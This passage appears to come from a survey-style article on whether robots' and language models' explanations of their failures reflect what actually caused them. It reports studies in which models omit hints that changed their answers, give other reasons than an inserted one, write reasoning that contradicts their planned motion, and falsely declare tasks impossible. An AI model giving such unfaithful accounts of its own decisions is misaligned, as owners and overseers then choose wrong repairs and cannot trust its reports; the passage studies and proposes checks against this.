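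A later version shows that a rationalization can include information the agent never used. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) found that an agent could learn to play well while seeing only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog. They trained one explanation program on the same window and another on the whole board. The whole-board program gave longer explanations that mentioned distant logs and future moves. When the researchers asked 65 people which style they would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake, 46 chose the whole-board style and 17 chose the narrower one.

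People described the whole-board explanations as evidence of planning. But if the program explained an agent that saw only the window, it could attribute a move to a log that the agent couldn't see. The study did not measure this mismatch, because participants judged moves made by human players. It does show that people may prefer the style that gives the program more room to invent reasons.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales may need a more technical explanation alongside them. A household robot that used the same method without such a warning might say, "I took the short way so your coffee would stay hot." That would be a plausible reason for a person carrying the cup, but it may not be why the robot chose the route.

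### How invented details get in

Language models can invent false explanations without anyone intending it. One cause is missing or misread sensor data. If papers cover a laptop, the object detector doesn't list it, and a language model reading the list may explain that the robot "took the shortest clear route across the desk". That explanation agrees with the robot's records even though the route wasn't clear. Sound can mislead in the same way. For example, REFLECT might label the sound of coffee running over a keyboard as a running tap.

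Common sense fills the gaps that remain. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause $c$ after seeing evidence $e$:

$$P(c \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(e \mid c')\,P(c')}$$

If the evidence $e$ is equally likely under every cause $c$, the terms $P(e \mid c)$ cancel and $P(c \mid e) = P(c)$, so the most likely cause is whichever was most likely before seeing the evidence. Suppose that 70% of the spills described in ordinary writing are blamed on slips, 25% on overfull cups and 5% on a badly chosen route. If the camera images fit all three causes equally well, a perfect reasoner using those frequencies would still give a slip a 70% probability. A language model doesn't explicitly carry out this calculation, but it has learned from such writing, and it may state "the cup slipped" without giving the probability. The usual frequencies are also a poor guide for a robot whose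 objective ignores laptops.

The evidence on robot failures fits this account. Half of the vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested nearly always named a cause, even when the images could not reveal it. Models can also be wrong about what happened, as Navasardyan and colleagues' models were when they misjudged whether a robot had succeeded. Scores like REFLECT's count a whole explanation as right or wrong, so they don't show which of its claims are wrong. They also compare explanations only with faults that the experimenters knew about, so they don't test what an explanation claims about the robot's decision.

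The question itself can also introduce a detail. "Why did the cup slip?" assumes that the cup slipped, and a model that answers it as asked has to give a reason for the slip. Even "What caused the failure?" assumes that something failed, which may lead a model to describe a fault in a successful run.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test how well a model's explanation matches what influenced its answer by adding an influence themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual method, which Turpin and colleagues used in 2023 when they argued that models' stated reasoning is systematically unfaithful. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint toward an option the model did not pick, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint caused the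 switch, and an explanation that doesn't mention the professor has left out the cause.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with three small open models. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers didn't mention the hint. An owner who says "I think the grip was too weak" gives her robot the same kind of hint. The robot may adopt her diagnosis and explain it without mentioning that she suggested it.

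However, Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving something out is different from saying something false. When they sampled many answers instead of one, a model that had omitted the professor often mentioned him in another attempt. The chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. The models hardly ever mentioned hints given as metadata or small marks, however many attempts they had. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers whose reasoning had omitted the hint, so the reasoning had still contributed to those answers.

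If the coffee robot's objective ignores laptops, "I took the shortest route" could be true but of little help to its owner, because it omits the problem she needs to correct. She would also normally hear only one explanation, not 16.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested explanations that a model gives after the fact, which is when the owner of a failed robot would ask for one. They used three models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked each model for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein.

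The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, giving it a reason to leave that item out. Some of the reasons were *plausible*, such as Einstein's name having been used by pseudoscientific groups. Others were *extreme* and expressed hatred of humans. Finally, the researchers asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The table gives averages over all 50 requests.

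| Model | Expected item still in the list (plausible / extreme) | Inserted reason given when asked (plausible / extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

Without the inserted sentence, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time, so the reasoning text clearly affected the lists. When the models explained the lists afterwards, they often gave other reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. They were much less likely to mention an extreme reason than a plausible one, which suggests that their explanations depended partly on how acceptable the reason sounded.

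The paper is unclear about whether the researchers asked the follow-up question after every list or only when the item was missing. If they asked it every time, the figures for DeepSeek-R1 would understate how often it gave the real reason, since many of its lists still included the item. The figures for the two Qwen models would change little. The experiment used lists rather than robots, and the researchers supplied the reasons, but its question is very close to "Why didn't you go round the laptop?"

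### Does a robot's written reasoning control its movements?

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before the robot moves, for example "The cup is in the gripper. Move right, keeping clear of the laptop." This text is a record of the robot's decision only if changing the text would change the movement, though an owner might assume that it always is.

In some driving models, the written reasoning hardly affects the planned path. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 scenes of real driving. The model received camera images and a text description of the car's speed, recent movements and route, wrote its reasoning, and then planned the next few seconds. The reasoning it learned from was a rationalization that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the path a human driver had taken.

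| Version of the driving model | Planning score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Writes reasoning, then plans | 92.56 |
| Same model, with the decision in its reasoning replaced by an incompatible one | 92.39 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.58 |
| Trained without reasoning or images | 92.92 |
| Trained with reasoning and images, but without speed, movements and route | 54.56 |

The model planned almost entirely from the car's recent motion, and its reasoning made no useful difference. In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the text still supported the correct direction while the plan went the other way, so a passenger reading the text would have found nothing wrong with it.

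Driving models could score well in much ordinary traffic by continuing what the car was already doing. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore tested them on unusual scenes. They edited hazards such as a fallen cyclist or a fire into 66 images and checked whether the model's reasoning and planned path both responded to the hazard. A model they had trained for accurate paths passed in 4.5% of the scenes. In one, it wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. The best model, which was also rewarded for consistent reasoning, passed in 7.6%, or about two more scenes. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the responses.

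Foutter and colleagues separate *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They also point out that consistent text does not prove faithfulness. A model could compute its path some other way and write a matching explanation, much as the Frogger program did.

*Do What You Say* (2025) defines a faithfulness gap as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Such a gap shows that the text was wrong about what happened, but the text may have described the robot's decision accurately. For example, if the coffee robot writes "keep the cup level" and the cup slips, the plan may still have guided every movement.

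### A robot whose text does matter

The results differ for a simulated robot arm running DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning as plain text before each short burst of movement. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed the object's name in the instruction, the reasoning text or both. The ten tasks shared one scene, so the robot could identify its task only from language. They ran 600 attempts for each combination.

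| Instruction | Reasoning text | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Right object | Right object | 97.3% |
| Right object | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Right object | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, correct reasoning text raised its success rate by almost 48 percentage points, so the text must have influenced its movements. However, the text only partly explained them. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct text would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of its normal performance, but the robot remained 38 points below that level. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene narrowed down what to do, wrong text reduced success by only 3 to 6 points.

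Some words in the robot's reasoning also influence its movements more than others. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), this line of work found that the movements depended on the objects named, but hardly at all on spatial terms or the order of the steps. An owner who reads "pick up the cup, then pass to the left of the laptop" could therefore put some trust in "cup" and much less in "left".

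The text may matter here because of how the model was trained. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that reasoning learned only by imitation didn't help when the physical conditions changed: success fell by 32.0 points with it and 31.6 points without any reasoning. The researchers therefore also rewarded the model for completing tasks, which ties the text to the result. This doesn't always work. Song and colleagues used a similar reward on their driving model, and its plans still didn't depend on its reasoning.

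If the text controls the robot's movement, a person can use it to repair the robot. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which rewriting a robot's reasoning from human feedback raised success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. The same edit would have no effect on a robot like Song and colleagues' driving model.

Many robots will have no written reasoning to edit. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained a policy with written reasoning but randomly left the reasoning out of some examples, so that the policy could later act without writing any. On a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks, it succeeded about 90% of the time, the same as the version that wrote its reasoning, and ran about three times as fast. On a real robot, writing the reasoning still gave the best results. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for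 Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses the same technique to keep a policy from depending on its text, and *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) moves all the reasoning into training. These methods make robots faster, but if such a robot spills coffee, a program has to write any explanation afterwards.

### What people do with a wrong explanation

There is little direct evidence on how people act on a false explanation from a robot. Most user studies, like Khanna and colleagues' shelf study, give people true explanations because they test wording or timing.

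The closest evidence comes from a search task in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), which studied whether people should follow a robot's advice, not how they repair the robot. Each participant worked with one of eight versions of a robot that reported its assessment of every location to be cleared. Half of the versions were always right, and the other half had a faulty camera and could not sense threats that required a camera. Some versions gave only the assessment, while others added their level of confidence or what their sensors had observed. Among people who had a faulty robot, better explanations went with better decisions. A likely reason is that the extra information helped them notice when the robot's conclusion was unreliable.

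Some studies of failure explanations produced wrong or misleading ones by accident. The older system's explanations in Das and Chernova's study and the message about the undetected screw in LeMasurier and colleagues' study both left many people with a wrong idea of the cause. Das and colleagues' network also made plausible errors, such as confusing "too far away" with "too close to other objects".

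None of these studies gave one group a true explanation and another a false one for the same failure, then watched both groups carry out a repair. Khanna and colleagues' setup would suit this well. The robot could tell some people that the pen box was too heavy and others that the lower shelf was out of reach, and the researchers could count how many in each group put the box on the correct shelf. In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues proposed a related experiment that would add more and more errors to a robot's rationalizations to find out when people lose confidence in it. People might lose confidence late, since those in the shelf study were about as satisfied with explanations that led them to the wrong shelf as with ones that didn't.

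### When a false explanation still leads to the right repair

An owner may not care why her robot did something, as long as the explanation helps her fix the robot. This is a reasonable defence of rationalization when the true cause and the false one require the same repair.

| True cause | False explanation | What the owner does | Next cup carried past a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup was wet | "The grip was too weak." | Tightens the grip | Probably safe |
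| The robot did not detect the laptop | "The cup was too full." | Puts a lid on the cup | Probably safe, as long as the lid is on |
| The objective ignores laptops | "Papers were hiding the laptop." | Clears the papers away | At risk, because the route is the same |
| The robot did not detect the laptop | "The objective ignores laptops." | Gives new demonstrations | At risk, because the robot still can't detect the laptop |

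A repair can work even when the explanation behind it is false. A tighter grip can hold a wet cup, and a lid protects the keyboard whatever the robot's reason for its route. Designers can therefore recommend a repair that covers several possible causes. For example, Bonin and colleagues' door-opening robot corrected both timing and force after a first repair had failed.

The last two rows show where the defence fails. New demonstrations correct the robot's objective, while clearing the papers improves what it can see, so a false explanation of its decision can lead the owner to choose the wrong repair. The explanation also affects how she expects the robot to behave in other situations. If she believes that papers caused the spill, she may trust the robot to carry coffee past a tablet on a clear table.

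She may also take a long time to find out that the repair was wrong. Suppose the robot spills coffee whenever a laptop is on its route, which happens on one day in ten. If the repair does nothing and she judges it by the next ten days, the chance that she sees no spills and concludes it worked is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

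## How can an explanation be checked against the robot's records?

Some false explanations conflict with data the robot already has, and comparing the two is an easy way to catch them. Others are consistent with every entry in the log, so catching them requires running the task again. The checks below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

Suppose the coffee robot has kept the following log, with invented entries.

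| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:02 | Gripper closed on cup, grip force 20 N (usual setting 20 N) |
| 2 | 00:04 | Cup lifted, tilt 1° |
| 3 | 00:06 | Arm moving toward desk, grip force 20 N |
| 4 | 00:07 | Arm turning at 90° per second (usual speed 45°) |
| 5 | 00:08 | Cup tilt 24°, grip force 20 N |
| 6 | 00:08 | Dark liquid on laptop |
| 7 | 00:10 | Cup on desk, tilt 1° |
| 8 | 00:11 | Gripper open, subgoal "cup on desk" satisfied |

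A language model processes the log and generates this explanation for the owner: "The coffee spilled because the arm turned too fast. The grip was weaker than usual, and the cup was too full."

### Limiting the model to structured records

A model that reads a log can't misread a video, but it can still add details that aren't in the log. For example, no line above records how full the cup was, so a claim about that would have no support in the log.

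*RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) has a language model look up each fact it needs. Before the robot starts an action, the system explains problems that would block it, such as not holding a knife when told to slice a lettuce. The model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, writes questions about what the action requires and calls tools, which are small programs that look up an object's state or measure its distance. A supervising program adds a warning if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist or gives its final answer before a tool has returned its result.

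In 260 simulated household cases, the system explained 88.8% correctly. The same model without the tools, but with a full description of the scene in its prompt, explained 76.2% correctly. Part of the gap arose because the description left out distances, so that version explained none of the cases where the target was out of reach. The system's tools also drew on the simulator's true object states. When a vision-language model supplied the tools' answers instead, correct explanations of blocked objects fell from 75% to 8.3%. Even with reliable tools, the model sometimes assumed a fact instead of using a tool to check it.

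Other systems retrieve only part of the robot's records. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes earlier work that searches the robot's logs for relevant entries because the whole log is too long for the language model. The system in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* retrieves a finished narrative from the robot's knowledge base and uses the language model only to rewrite it.

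*Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that writes programs for a simulated arm and revises them after each failure. In one run, the gripper closed on air beside a drawer handle. The software correctly reported that the gripper had closed, and the model concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked. The model then gave up on another task with the same drawer.

The Skeptic system adds a log of what each action physically achieved and marks every entry as a robot reading, a camera observation or an inference. When the robot missed a bowl, the log recorded that the gripper's jaws had closed to 4.0 mm and that the nearest surface was 2.6 cm beyond them. The system inferred from these entries that the gripper was empty. In a drawer-opening task, the model with such a log attributed the failure to its grasp on the handle, changed its approach and opened the drawer.

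| Test | Error measured | Before grounding | After grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues | Wrong or missing explanations | 24% | 11% |
| Sun and colleagues | Tasks, out of 60, that the model falsely declared impossible | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Pathak and Krishna, four of six models | Wrong diagnoses of slips, from images and then from force readings | 66–69% | 46–54% |
| Pathak and Krishna, the other two models | Same | 69% | 71% |

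Sun and colleagues also changed which lessons the model could save for later tasks, but that change alone reduced the false claims only to 16, so the log probably accounts for most of the improvement. The model still made some errors, such as declaring the task impossible in a test with nuts after its own attempts failed. Pathak and Krishna gave the models the force readings only as a ten-line text summary, which loses some of the detail.

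### Requiring a line for each claim

*F4R* (2026) describes a robot that learns from its failures. Each diagnosis must give the earliest frame in which the failure is visible and cite its evidence by camera view and printed frame number, so a person can check one frame instead of watching the whole recording.

In the coffee example, this rule would expose the claim about the full cup immediately, because the model would have no line to cite. A simple program can also reject references to things that don't exist. In Love and colleagues' test, a small model kept naming a nonexistent variable, and such a program would have caught nearly all of its explanations.

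A model can also cite a real line that doesn't support its claim. For example, it might write "The grip was weaker than usual (line 5)" when line 5 records the usual 20 N. The output format of *F4R*'s diagnosis step fixes the answer to "did the task succeed?" as "no", so on a successful run the step would have to find evidence for a failure that never happened.

### A verdict on each claim

A separate program or model can check an explanation by reading the lines it cites. *RoboGaze* (2026) makes a similar check on videos generated by robot world models, which predict what a robot's actions will look like. One stage proposes failures, and a critic then re-examines each one with its time span and evidence. The critic accepts the proposed failure, rejects it or merges it with another report of the same event. For example, it should reject a claim that an object disappeared if the object only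 passed behind something else. The paper describes the critic's review as key to the system's reliability on clips that contain no failure.

A similar check of the coffee explanation needs a verdict for claims that the records can't settle.

| Claim | Relevant lines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee spilled because the arm turned too fast | 4, 5 and 6: the arm turned at twice its usual speed, and a second later the cup tilted and liquid appeared | Supported |
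| The grip was weaker than usual | 1, 3 and 5: the force stayed at the usual 20 N | Contradicted |
| The cup was too full | None | Not recorded |

The checker can delete the claim about the grip. It should keep the claim about the full cup as an open question, because the owner poured the coffee and may know the answer.

Ordinary code can compare a grip force with its usual value, so a model is needed only to turn the explanation into a question about the log. Code can also check for failures during the run. In *Code-as-Monitor* (2024), a vision-language model writes a short monitoring program at the start of each subgoal, and the system tests every branch of the program before using it. The model isn't called again until the next subgoal, so it has fewer chances to hallucinate an observation. *FRAMES* (2026) gives each physical skill of a humanoid robot a "monitor contract" that lists its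 preconditions, its success condition and its failure conditions.

When a robot breaks one of these conditions, the explanation can cite a definite event. But someone or something has to choose the conditions in advance. *Code-as-Monitor* takes its thresholds from a prepared list for common tasks and from the model's general knowledge for others. If the limit for the cup's tilt had been 30°, the monitor would have missed the spill.

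### Letting the system say that it does not know

For the full cup, the honest explanation is "My records don't show how full the cup was." Current vision-language models are bad at deciding when to say something like this. Pathak and Krishna gave six models a list of causes that also included the answer "cannot be determined." In three of the six combinations of model and failure type in which they tried moving this answer, the models chose it in 78% to 100% of cases when it was last on the list, but in 6% or less when it was first. With the answer first, one model chose whichever option came second in 33 of 35 cases.

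The models' stated confidence was no more useful. For every slip, one model gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 and another gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on how often a model has been right on similar failures.

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right. Pathak and Krishna count costs in retries: 1 for the correct repair and 10 more for a wrong one. Acting on the diagnosis then has an expected cost of

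$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 11 = 11 - 10p$$

Asking a person costs 3. They assume that the answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is

$$3 + 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.15\,(11 - 10p) + 0.05 \cdot 11 = 6 - 1.5p$$

Acting and asking have the same expected cost when $p$, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking would cost 5.4 and acting 7.0, while one that is right 80% of the time should act, because acting would cost 3.0 and asking 4.8. If a question cost 6 instead of 3, the threshold would drop to 0.24. When the stated cost changed, none of the models adjusted how often it asked in line with this shift.

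A question helps only if the robot understands the reply. Four models reached 70% to 81% accuracy after asking a simulated helper who used the same words as the list of causes. When the helper spoke more naturally ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, but changed little for the other two.

### Changing the suspected cause and running the task again

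The claim that the arm turned too fast passed the log check but could still be false. The log shows a fast turn followed by a tilt, but not what would have happened at the usual speed.

To find out whether the unusual speed caused the spill, the owner covers the laptop, fills the cup with water and has the robot repeat the trip five times at its usual speed. If the cup tilts between 22° and 25° every time, the speed wasn't the cause. The cup may have tilted because a loose wrist joint gives way whenever the arm turns. If she clamps the wrist, runs the arm at the higher speed and sees a tilt of only 1°, she has good evidence that the joint is at fault. Without these reruns, she would have slowed the arm down, and the next cup would have spilled too.

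Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make the same argument about software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. They say that someone who reads a finished transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. *Skill2Real* (2026) applies a similar principle by instructing its diagnosing model to separate observed facts from hypotheses about causes, suggest a test that would distinguish the plausible explanations, and avoid basing a lasting repair on an untested one.

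Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, measured how often causes proposed from a log were confirmed by rerunning the task. They also worked with software agents, which in this test searched the web and answered questions. After a failure, a model names a suspected step and rewrites the plan or message at that point. The agents then resume from there three times. The researchers counted a cause as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the change but made little or no progress.

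| Result | Suspected causes (of 234) |
|---|---|
| Validated | 49 (21%) |
| Partly validated: the agents got further but still failed | 16 (7%) |
| Refuted | 46 (20%) |
| Inconclusive | 123 (53%) |

The reruns refuted almost as many of GPT-4o's proposed causes as they validated, though a newer model might do better. In one refuted case, GPT-4o blamed an agent for failing to open a file that the agent had already opened. When the agents were told to open the file, they did so and failed again. Many cases were inconclusive because the agents never carried out the change. The same could happen when a robot reruns a task, so its log should confirm that the arm turned at 45° per second before anyone draws a conclusion from the result.

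A successful rerun can also be luck. Suppose a cup tips on one trip in three. If nobody changes anything, at least two of three reruns will still succeed with a probability of

$$3 \cdot \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{20}{27} \approx 74\%$$

Runs with a change need to be compared with runs without it. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a system that reports a primary cause, its observed value and a better range for it, then tries one correction. If the failure happens only sometimes, one success would be weak evidence that the reported cause was right.

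Everything except the suspected cause should also stay the same, which is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a software task and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the task's tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Final outcomes were the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. Similarly, a wet cup on a desk might dry before a robot's second attempt. To handle this in its computed retries, *WhatIf* keeps lasting properties, such as mass and friction, and draws new values for temporary disturbances.

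Reruns on real hardware need a person to reset the scene and may damage objects. *Recova* (2026) moves them into a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workstation. A coding agent adjusts the objects' positions and how they make contact until a replay of a recorded movement matches the real camera images. The match may not show how slippery a cup is, since friction is hard to see. *EAST* (2026) warns that contact forces, sensing and controller timing can differ between a twin and the physical robot. A cause confirmed in simulation is still worth testing once, carefully, on the real robot.

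### What each score can miss

Researchers need to score explanations in bulk, and each of the usual methods overlooks some errors.

Human raters accept any correct wording, but they may disagree about what went wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed the human labels for 29 failed runs of software agents and considered 14 of them uncertain, often because the agent made several attempts, each with a different mistake. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others, so a low score may partly reflect poor labels. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, GPT-5.6 Sol examined each failed run three times, and human reviewers checked its suggestions against the recorded states. The suggestions save reviewers work but may bias them toward the model's answer.

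Exact match, which Das and colleagues used for their network, rejects correct paraphrases. Text overlap is more lenient but can score a false explanation above a true one. Suppose the reference is "The cup slipped because the grip was too weak." The false explanation "The cup slipped because the grip was too strong" shares eight of its nine words, while the true explanation "It slid out as the gripper wasn't holding tightly" shares only "the".

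Scores based on meaning avoid this problem, but they don't detect mistakes in the reference. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* measures how close each rewritten explanation is in meaning to the narrative it came from. A faithful rewrite of a false narrative would still score well.

Model judges have a similar weakness. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tells its judge to ignore surface wording and rely mainly on the video and a stated reason for the failure. If the stated reason is wrong, the judge will reward a recovery that addresses the wrong fault. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* averages labels from a model and from people, which could hide a large difference if the two disagreed, but it reports satisfactory agreement between them.

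Some scores also have misleading names. Pacaud and colleagues use "faithfulness" for how often Guardian's verdict matches the conclusion of its own written analysis. A model could get a perfect score even if its analyses described slips that never happened.

Localization accuracy measures whether the system found the right moment or step. Ye and colleagues, for instance, score it separately from explanation. In the coffee example, "the failure happened while carrying the cup" is correct whether the cause was the arm's speed or the loose wrist, so a system with a perfect score would not help the owner choose a repair.

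A repair can succeed even if the robot's explanation is wrong. Suppose the robot blames a weak grip for tilting a cup, and the owner has to restart it to change the grip setting. If the restart also recalibrates the wrist, the next cup will stay level for that reason, and the false explanation will seem correct. Restarting the robot without changing the grip would reveal the mistake. Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each make the same failed run succeed, so one successful repair doesn't identify the cause.

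A failed repair doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong either. Sun and colleagues retested their model on seven tasks where it had failed every test. When they removed or rewrote the false claims of impossibility in its notes and required it to try three different strategies, it succeeded in 9 of 350 attempts. When they gave it strategies prepared by a stronger model, it succeeded in 342. Correcting the diagnosis did little until the model also had a workable repair. For this reason, *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) uses a diagnosis only to organise possible corrections, and accepts a correction only if it passes the simulator's success test.

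### Delay and missing sensors

Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues' system took about 4.5 seconds per case. This is acceptable before an action or after a failure, but too slow for the cup in the log, which tipped within a second. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that out-of-date observations and slow monitors can delay detection, and concludes that no single method detects every failure. Monitors written in ordinary code are faster, which is one reason *Code-as-Monitor* does not run its vision-language model during a subgoal.

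A check is also limited to what the robot has recorded. Without a force sensor in the gripper, the claim of a weak grip would be marked "not recorded" instead of "contradicted", so this false claim could not be ruled out. Software can leave gaps too. Skeptic's log tracks only objects that the robot's program has already used its vision system to look for. If the program never looked for a laptop, the log would have no record of one to check a claim against.

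### Policies that leave no plan to log

Skeptic can build its log because its robot runs programs made of named actions. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may leave only images, joint positions, forces and the original instruction. Those are enough to check whether the cup tipped above the laptop, but they contain no record of the intended steps.

An outside monitor can supply some of the missing structure. *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses only the instruction and the cameras to estimate which phase of the task the robot has reached, whether it has failed and whether it has finished. An explanation can cite these estimates, but they come from an observer and can't show why the policy chose a route past the laptop. Moving the laptop remains the better test of that.

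Another option is to monitor the policy's internal activity, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does. On two sets of simulated tasks, a monitor that used the raw activity raised alarms sooner than one that used a smaller set of named features. But 29% to 38% of the raw-activity monitor's alarms came before the simulator's recorded start of the failure, compared with 7% to 21% for the named-feature monitor. An early alarm may be a useful forecast, but there is no visible event to support an explanation based on it.

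Investigators can also change the policy's internal components in a rerun, though the results are easy to misread. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* gives a toy example in which a robot drives at 1 metre per second toward a person 2 metres away. One component detects the person and should trigger the brakes, but another suppresses it, and the robot comes within the 0.3-metre safety limit after 1.7 seconds. If an investigator switches off the suppressor and reruns the scene, the robot brakes, but a third component, which restores the robot's speed whenever it drops, partly counteracts the braking. The robot settles at half its original speed and still crosses the limit after 3.3 seconds.

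That rerun seems to show that the suppressor was not at fault, although the suppressor did block the brakes. The robot stops in time only if the investigator also holds the speed-restoring component at zero, its value throughout the original run. A repair therefore has to change both components. The toy policy has three components, but a real one may have millions of internal units to search for such backups. The paper reports no experiments on a real policy.
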